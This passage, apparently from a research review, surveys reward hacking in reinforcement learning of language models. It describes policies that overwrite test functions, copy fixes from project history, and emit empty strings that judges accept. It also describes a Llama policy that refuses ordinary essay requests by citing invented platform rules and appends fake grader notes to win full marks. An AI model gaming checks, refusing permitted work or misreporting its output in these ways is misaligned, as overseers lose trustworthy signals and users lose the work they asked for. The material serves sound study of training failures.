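An agent that works in a real code repository can also look for an existing fix and copy it. The bugs in its training tasks usually come from public projects whose developers fixed them long ago, so the solution exists somewhere, perhaps in the project's later history or on a website. A copied fix usually works, so the reward reinforces searching for one, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

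The Qwen team tried to block these sources before training. It deleted later changes from each project's history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then checked the commands and edits in each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) and labelled suspicious behaviour. The model, a version of Qwen-Turbo, passed the tests in 59.99% of its rollouts overall.

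| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix from an outside source | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving solution files or patches | 4.32% | 72.34% |
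| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Rollouts that took the most common shortcut, fitting the patch to visible tests, passed less often than average. Rollouts without this behaviour passed about 64% of the time, as inferred from the figures. The final tests in this setup include some that the developers added along with their fix, so a patch that fits only the tests already in the repository will often fail. Rollouts that involved tampering passed even less often. Rollouts that retrieved the solution were rare, but they passed 12 points more often than average.

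The Qwen team concludes that hardening an environment reduces the reward for exploiting the weaknesses it addresses, but agents can still earn reward through shortcuts that depend on their own search for information. That makes sense, since developers can hide tests and clean up a history in advance but can't anticipate every place where a capable agent might find the answer. The team later added a monitor that penalizes such searches during training.

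However, we can't tell from the pass rates which behaviours training would strengthen. An agent may take shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, in which case the low pass rates partly reflect harder tasks. GRPO compares each rollout with others on the same task, not with the overall average. If honest attempts at a task pass 20% of the time and overfitted patches pass 30%, training would favour overfitting, even though 30% is far below 59.99%. The Qwen team doesn't report pass rates for each task, so its table doesn't rule this out for the 30% of rollouts that fitted the visible tests.

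### Overwriting the tests

In the most active cases, the model replaces the tests with its own. This behavior can spread quickly when the environment permits it, as it did in one experiment with Qwen3 4B, a small model. The model had to solve medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. To grade a solution, the environment called a function, `run_tests()`, that contained the test cases. If the model's code defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one. The prompt gave the function's name but didn't mention that the model could replace it.

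Before training, the model tried to replace the tests with its own in 0.09% of its outputs. With 256 outputs in each training step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps. The rate rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps. At step 200, the end of training, about 79% of outputs on new problems failed the real tests but passed the model's own. In another 14%, the model solved the problem but still replaced the tests. When the researchers trained the same model on the same problems without the loophole, it tried to replace the tests in almost none of its outputs.

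The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain how such a rare behaviour could take over. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, so if one replaced the tests and the other 15 failed, that one would have had an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Replacing the tests also works on every problem, like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment. In some runs the model later lost part of its ability to solve the problems, as correct solutions that also replaced the tests gave way to incorrect ones.

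Other models in similar environments have behaved differently. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only two of eight models learned to overwrite the program that graded them. In another study, Phi-4-mini eventually did so in 99.9% of its outputs and solved only 1.2% of the problems on the first attempt. Its early attempts to overwrite the grader failed and the behaviour receded, but it later returned and succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward.

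A policy can also learn about hacking before reinforcement learning begins. In the first of these studies, the researchers trained six models to imitate another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a reasoning model in training at OpenAI often described how it would cheat the tests before it wrote the code to do so. In those cases the hack was plainly not accidental. The Qwen3 4B experiment provides no such evidence because the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning mode, and the model learned to replace the tests without writing out a plan.

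### When weak tests do little damage

None of this proves that ordinary gaps in a test suite make a trained model worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this directly, with a design and success criteria that the researcher fixed in advance. The researcher trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps on the same 250 exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One copy got its reward from the original tests, about three per exercise. The other got its reward from the extra tests in an extended version of MBPP, which has about 105 tests per exercise. The researcher repeated this with five random seeds, and then with two other small models.

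The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Both copies improved, and on exercises they hadn't seen, graded with the extra tests, the copy trained on weak tests finished 0.20 points behind the other. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half of what the researcher had decided in advance to tolerate.

The accepted outputs explain part of this. About half of those that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones were actually wrong. The others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how they were run. False positives also stayed at about 15% of rewarded outputs throughout training, much like the constant ratio in the eight-patch example.

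The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong programs. On the exercise that was the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't converged on one trick there. The researcher interprets this as selection among errors the model already made, not as learned exploitation.

Less reassuringly, the copy trained on weak tests finished 1.6 points behind on unseen exercises whose original tests were weak. But the researcher ran this comparison only after seeing the data, five exercises account for most of the gap, and the other two models didn't clearly show the same gap.

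This result is consistent with the rapid spread of overwritten tests. A wrong program that exploits a gap in one exercise's tests is useless on the next exercise, whereas replacing the test function works on all of them. Special-casing could be either task-specific or general. A table of answers helps on only one task, but the habit of finding the tested inputs and writing a table for them would carry over to any task where the policy can see the tests.

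The leaky-suite study is good evidence that incomplete tests don't automatically corrupt a model, but the result may not hold for models that can work out what the tests contain. Its models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and even a longer run, which also showed no growth in false positives, lasted only 800 steps. The exercises take a few lines of code and leave little room for clever shortcuts. A frontier agent that can read test files, search the web and plan over hundreds of actions can discover shortcuts that a model of this size can't. In the Qwen team's much more realistic setting, shortcuts did increase during unmonitored training.

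### Why guessing pays

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference seldom accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report one set of measurements in which at least 99% of the mathematical answers these programs accepted were right. Their scoring still encourages wrong guesses, because an incorrect answer and an honest "I don't know" both get zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the situation to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a model gives its best guess a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365, as for a stranger's birthday. They prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer, as long as the score can only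 be 0 or 1 and abstentions always get 0.

The argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is mainly about the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it couldn't find the bug scores no better than one that submits a broken patch.

A test-verified reward creates the same incentive during training. Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a factual question: one correct answer, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The table shows their advantages in GRPO under the usual reward and under one that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

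| Response | Number | Advantage with scores of 0 and 1 | Advantage with −1 for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | +2.65 | +2.34 |
| Wrong guess | 6 | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | −0.38 | +0.90 |

Under the usual reward, training discourages an honest abstention as much as a fabricated answer, and lucky guesses raise the average reward for guessing. The deduction for wrong answers makes abstaining better than guessing on a question that the policy gets right only one time in seven, while a correct answer still receives the highest reward.

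When all eight responses to a question fail, training gives the policy no signal about whether to abstain. The policy therefore learns to guess from questions where guesses occasionally succeed. On every such question, a correct guess scores higher than "I don't know," so the tendency to guess can spread to other questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

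$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, as in the table, and 9 points at a threshold of 90%. They want the instructions to state the threshold because otherwise a model can't tell how cautious to be, and no single model will do best at every level of caution.

The argument proves which behavior maximizes a model's score, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive. Vempala, one of the four researchers, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. Some false statements originate in pretraining, where the model sees many facts only once, with no pattern from which to infer them. The same researchers show that errors on such facts are statistically hard to avoid. Later training doesn't always increase errors, and reinforcement learning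 with human or model feedback has reduced some common falsehoods.

Experiments support the practical side of the argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to training with test-verified rewards. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward determined the balance between reducing wrong answers and preserving accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published a new version of the original argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

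### Correct work that the grader rejects

Answer checkers reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where there are more ways to phrase an answer. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct responses had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

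A checker's settings can matter as much as the quality of the answers. In another audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's rejections. The audit also found a rare fault that let wrong answers through. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

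Policies adapt to these rules, usually in harmless ways. Some learned to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that a common checker looks for. This makes a rising reward harder to interpret, because a policy that has only learned the format will seem to have improved at mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the answer-extraction method alone can shift a benchmark score by up to 10 points.

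Rejecting correct answers also harms learning. In one study, the trained policy scored 54.46 when a small model restored correct answers that the rules had rejected, and 51.82 without this correction. The loss is modest, which fits the earlier finding that false negatives do less harm than false positives at the same value of J.

Software tests also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks based on real code repositories. When either of two language models flagged a test as possibly too narrow, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch on the detail in question. The tests rejected this patch in 1,091 tasks, nearly half the total, and each rejection was a concrete example of a false negative. The two models' judgments differed on 128 of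 these tasks.

The tests often depend on details the task description doesn't state, such as the name of a new function or the exact wording of an error message. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists these unstated requirements and tests that contradict the instructions among the main defects its maintainers repaired. The Qwen team found tests that required the output to contain the original developers' typos.

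Good engineering alone doesn't earn the reward on these tasks, because the policy also has to guess the missing detail, remember it from pretraining or find the original fix. Defective tests may therefore be one reason why retrieving the solution was so well rewarded in the Qwen team's table, although the team didn't test this.

Adding tests to close gaps can create more of these false negatives. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the hacks he had found, 61.9% of the tests he could check failed on the reference patch.

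## Errors that persuade language-model judges

A language-model judge can accept a correct patch that fails the tests because of a function's name. But the judge also reads the comments, which don't affect test results, so a policy can raise its reward by changing what it says about its work without improving the work.

### How a judge turns text into a score

A judge receives a single text containing grading instructions, the user's request, the policy's output between markers, and sometimes a reference answer or rubric. The judge continues this text with a verdict, such as "yes" or a number, which the training program converts into a reward.

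Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 9. To get finer differences between outputs, they took the probability *p*(*x*) that the judge assigned to each possible score *x* and used the average as the reward:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Suppose a judge gives an essay a 70% chance of a 6, a 20% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8, for a score of 6.4. The policy then adds a sentence saying that the essay covers every point in the request. If this moves ten percentage points of probability from 6 to 7, the score rises to 6.5. If the other seven essays in the group all score 6.4, GRPO gives this essay an advantage of about +2.65, because it divides the essay's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is small here. The only passing patch among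 eight would get the same advantage.

The judge's probabilities depend on all the text it receives, including any self-praise in the output and any instructions to the judge that the policy inserts. Developers can warn the judge not to trust these passages, but the warning is also just text, and the judge may not follow it.

### Answers with nothing in them

Some responses get full reward from a judge without containing an answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report noticing this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge comparing each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses were only the words "Thought Process:". Most of the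 others were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

The researchers then tested ten empty responses on a range of judges. The ten included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. They presented the responses to each judge as answers to questions from five benchmarks, along with each question's reference answer.

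| Judge | Released | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, so a larger judge was not necessarily safer. The usual check on a judge, its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, close to GPT-4o's 0.90.

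Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They found some support for this when they removed the question from the prompt. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question. Letting the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote of five did not reliably reduce false positives. The average rate fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

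Training the judge on examples of the fault worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them had been in its training data.

Newer judges have fewer of these weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of them but accepted "{" on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other 12 strings in the test. Both models come from one developer, so these results are weak evidence about the newest judges from other companies.

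False-positive rates also depend heavily on the prompt. The older Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" as correct on 86% of the problems that Lyu and colleagues used, but on 12% of the problems from the MATH benchmark in the earlier study. Both sets were mathematics problems, and neither prompt included the question. So a developer who rewords a judge's instructions can't rely on an audit of the old version.

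### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge may have a weakness that a policy never discovers. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which weaknesses a policy would find, using a quantity they call exposure. It is the number of rewarded responses that a pattern can expect in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step, *p̂* is the share of the untrained policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and that the judge accepts on 63% of problems has an exposure of about 6.5. A pattern that makes up only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.7, even if the judge accepts it on 90% of problems.

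The researchers used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters that almost never wrote such patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns studied. They therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. Then they trained it against seven judges, in 36 runs of 300 steps each.

The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two. The policy did not come to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

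A judge's accuracy on normal answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. It graded normal answers more accurately than the original model (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. A judge with only half a billion parameters, trained specifically to check answers, accepted no such pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

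All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to these problems, so an accepted trick had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the judges accepted almost two thirds of responses, so the same trick had an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

Blocking a pattern helped only briefly. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited, the policy switched to another one with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance were right for three of the four runs with a blocked pattern.

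These results agree with experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted trigger words and found that a trigger's initial frequency mattered. Exposure also accounts for how often the judge accepts each trigger, since a real judge accepts some more often than others. However, exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted even more often took over later.

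The seeding is the main weakness of the study. Without it, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps, even against the most vulnerable judge. The policy of Zhao and colleagues collapsed without seeding. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 unseeded runs against a yes-or-no judge also collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Policies can therefore find such patterns by themselves, but nobody has tested how well exposure predicts which ones they will find. This kind of audit also can't include strategies that nobody has thought of.

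### Refusals that earn top marks

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, saw a policy develop such a strategy while testing whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against than judges that score immediately. They used one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, as the gold-standard judge and treated its scores as correct.

The gold judge scored about 164,000 responses to a wide range of user requests. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then trained three policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the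 gold judge score their responses to 1,000 new requests.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got almost perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the gold judge rose for a while and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Neither a penalty for moving away from the original policy nor rubrics written by the gold judge solved the problem.

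When reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters were used in training, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted this difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

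When the researchers read the Llama-3.1-8B policy's responses, they found that reasoning judges had not solved the problem, although the scores alone suggested they had. One user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write text, and offered help with other topics. It then added a line marking the end of the response and continued in the style of a grader's notes. According to these notes, the response had correctly refused, and the rules forbade essays, including ones of 350 words.

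No such rules existed, but the gold judge repeated them in its reasoning as if they were real, decided that a refusal was right and gave the response 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the policy's outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. The researchers had already told the judge to look for content designed to win a high score and to treat it as very poor work. The judge still failed to detect the strategy after they added rules specifically against it.

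The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing requests, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics questions, it scored only 39.1%.

Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It invented extra requirements for each task and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which counted in the policy's favour. The policies based on Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the policy.

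Letting a judge reason was not enough to keep the gold judge's scores high. The researchers trained some reasoning judges only on the gold judge's scores, without its written reasoning, and the gold judge's scores for policies trained against them fell, as they had with non-reasoning judges. Judges that reasoned for only 43 tokens on average also did much worse than those that used 982. One plausible explanation is that the judges that imitated the gold judge most closely also acquired its weaknesses, so policies that learned to fool them also fooled the gold judge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had similar weaknesses without being trained to imitate the gold judge.

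A person who had asked for the essay would have noticed at once that there wasn't one. These refusals are easy to recognize, so a developer can catch them by reading a few dozen outputs.

### When the rubric is at fault

Errors are harder to notice when a response also contains useful material. A rubric is supposed to help by replacing one overall judgment with a list of narrower questions, so that the judge relies less on a vague impression of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues studied the two weak points of rubrics separately, starting with judges that misapply the criteria.

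Researchers trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) on medical and science questions. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel members rejected.

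With the weak judge, the share of new credit given for things missing from the policy's answers rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions by the end of training. With the strong judge, the share did not grow, staying between 15% and 28%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise against the weak judge.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the judge was wrong in each of the 53,447 cases, then sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are invented.

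| Error | Share | Example of a criterion | What the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met | 36.0% | Names the drug's main risk and its warning signs | Only the risk |
| Implied but not stated | 34.6% | Explains why the blood tests are necessary | A recommendation to have them |
| Too loosely matched | 29.4% | States that the drug can damage the liver | A general remark about side effects |

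All three types of error increased during training, in nearly constant proportions. The strong judge made only about a seventh as many errors, in almost the same proportions. The policy apparently learned to write text that nearly met many criteria, which the weak judge counted as met, rather than converging on one trick as the refusing Llama policy did.

The weak judge's reward also kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, so a developer could not use it to detect the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no other judge. They showed the policy the rubric, collected its responses, and measured how likely the same policy was to write them without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

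To look for faults in the rubric, the researchers compared the medical policy's responses before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised the score for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the scores for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

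The rubrics help explain this outcome. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, and less than half of that weight required the judge to check whether statements were true. A policy can therefore score well by mentioning everything the rubric might include. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims. The policy met 60% of the criteria that required a safety disclaimer, up from 26%.

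Overall quality fell by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions with the weak judge. It still fell by 0.95 and 0.31 points, respectively, with the strong judge, even though that judge applied the rubric fairly well.

It is uncertain how much of the reversal comes from the missing penalties, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. They also instructed the models judging without a rubric to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it may have made the reversal look larger than more neutral instructions would have.

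Other researchers have started to modify the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the policy can't keep optimizing for the same list of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

### Length, authority and self-preference

Judges also have biases that apply to almost any task, and many favour longer responses. In the rubric study, medical responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Not all of this growth reflects bias, because a longer response can meet more criteria even when the judge is fair. Style can earn reward too. Gupta and Joshi report on a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers reworded the policy's responses, 43% of the reward it had gained in training disappeared.

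Language-model judges can accept an appeal to authority in place of an argument. One pattern that Lyu and colleagues tested was a claim that unspecified theorems prove the answer correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small judge from 2024, accepted this on 90% of problems. It accepted a claim to have analyzed the problem with "advanced algorithms" on 61%.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote. It matters most when the judge and the policy come from the same family. Liu and colleagues avoided a Qwen model as their gold judge because their small judges were Qwen models, and Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three companies. Neither study measured the effect of its choice. Judges from different companies can still share errors.

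In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for further biases. They took pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one wrong, and had a model rewrite the wrong answer to appeal to a suspected bias while keeping it wrong. They found both known biases and new ones, such as a preference for unusual information. Across seven judges with up to 14 billion parameters, the rewriting raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points in mathematics. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate rose from 37.7% to 47.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a harder benchmark the researchers built with the same method, four of five leading models did no better than chance.

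These figures measure how often a bias can mislead a judge, but not how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this by planting known biases in a judge and comparing how easily a policy discovers and exploits each one.

Even when the policy uses no tricks, its wrong answers become harder for a judge to detect as it improves, because they look more like right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

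## Errors that win over human raters

Human raters also struggle with wrong answers that look right. They can look up a source, run a program or redo a calculation, but every check takes time, and they often have only a few minutes for each answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references, which make an answer look as well sourced as real ones would until someone looks them up, and developers who collect preference data usually skip that check.

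### From the rater to the policy

Suppose a user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice and asks where to shelter in a storm. One reply accepts this claim and another corrects it. Raters who don't know the facts may find the first reply friendlier, and 62% of all raters choose it.

The reward model turns these choices into scores. On the usual scale, a reply that wins 62% of comparisons gets about 0.5 points more than its rival. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the policy that this training approaches:

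$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* before training and *r*(*y*) is its score. The number β describes how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original policy. If the original policy accepts the false belief in 20% of its replies, and each of these scores 0.5 points more than a correction, training has the following effect:

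| β | Replies that accept the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 10 | 97% |

The raters were divided, but the policy does not reproduce their division. With strong enough training it gives the majority's favorite almost every time.

Human raters overlook false statements that take effort to check, and they reward features that have little to do with quality. The reward model learns these preferences and adds errors of its own when it predicts how people would judge kinds of text they never compared. Reinforcement learning then mostly makes the resulting preferences more extreme.

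Adding more raters reduces only some of these errors. Mistakes from misreading or distraction largely cancel out in a big dataset, but a preference that most raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' choices in the same direction. They propose ways to test this idea but have no data yet.

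### What raters miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different errors affect a person's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

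The likely reason is that a rater recognizes a refusal at once but may need to do research to find a false statement. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

First impressions also affected how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. When the researchers showed them a response that a model had written for a different request, they reported more factual errors in it, even though its statements were no less true for being irrelevant.

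In another experiment, the researchers told models to write assertively, like an expert, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They then carefully checked a sample of the texts for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did and missed the most in assertive texts. The crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the cautious texts contained fewer. These texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

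Tone can therefore lead raters to miss false statements in an assertive text and doubt true ones in a cautious text. These mistakes don't prove that people would choose the assertive text if they saw the two side by side.

### Does a confident tone win?

Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people rated it. They could not tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or whether good texts seemed more assertive.

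Telling a model to be assertive raised its ratings only slightly, while telling it to be cautious produced the lowest ratings of all. Some of that drop may be deserved, because a model that writes as if it doesn't know the topic may give less useful answers. Models told to be cautious also refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) distinguished between answers worded plainly, with added certainty, and with hedges. They studied every stage from rater to policy, as well as users.

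Researchers had a reward model score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's". They also counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four public preference datasets, including some that developers had used to train this reward model. They then showed the openings to 25 people and asked them whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

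| Wording | Example | Reward model's average score | Frequency in preferred texts | Frequency in rejected texts | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 | – | – | About 90% |
| Added certainty | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% | About 90% |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% | About 10% |

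The raters in these datasets preferred plain texts to both hedged texts and texts with added certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with added certainty, and expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the texts they rejected. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with added certainty.

The reward model ranked the three wordings in the same order but with much larger differences. If its scores follow the usual scale, a gap of 5.89 points means a predicted probability of more than 99% that the plain reply would be preferred to the hedged one. The comparison is rough because the people judged complete texts on many topics, while the reward model scored short openings on one. It still suggests that a reward model can turn a slight dislike of hedging into a large penalty.

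Such a penalty would also explain a change that Zhou and colleagues found in the trained models. They asked versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 to answer questions and say how certain they were. The models expressed doubt more often than certainty before training with human feedback, and certainty more often than doubt after it. To follow the instructions, a model had to express certainty or doubt rather than give a plain answer, and the reward model scores expressions of doubt far lower than expressions of certainty.

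There is fairly good evidence that human raters prefer answers without hedges, but only weak evidence that they prefer answers with added expressions of confidence. People relied on plain statements as often as on statements that claimed certainty, so a policy can sound confident simply by dropping its hedges.

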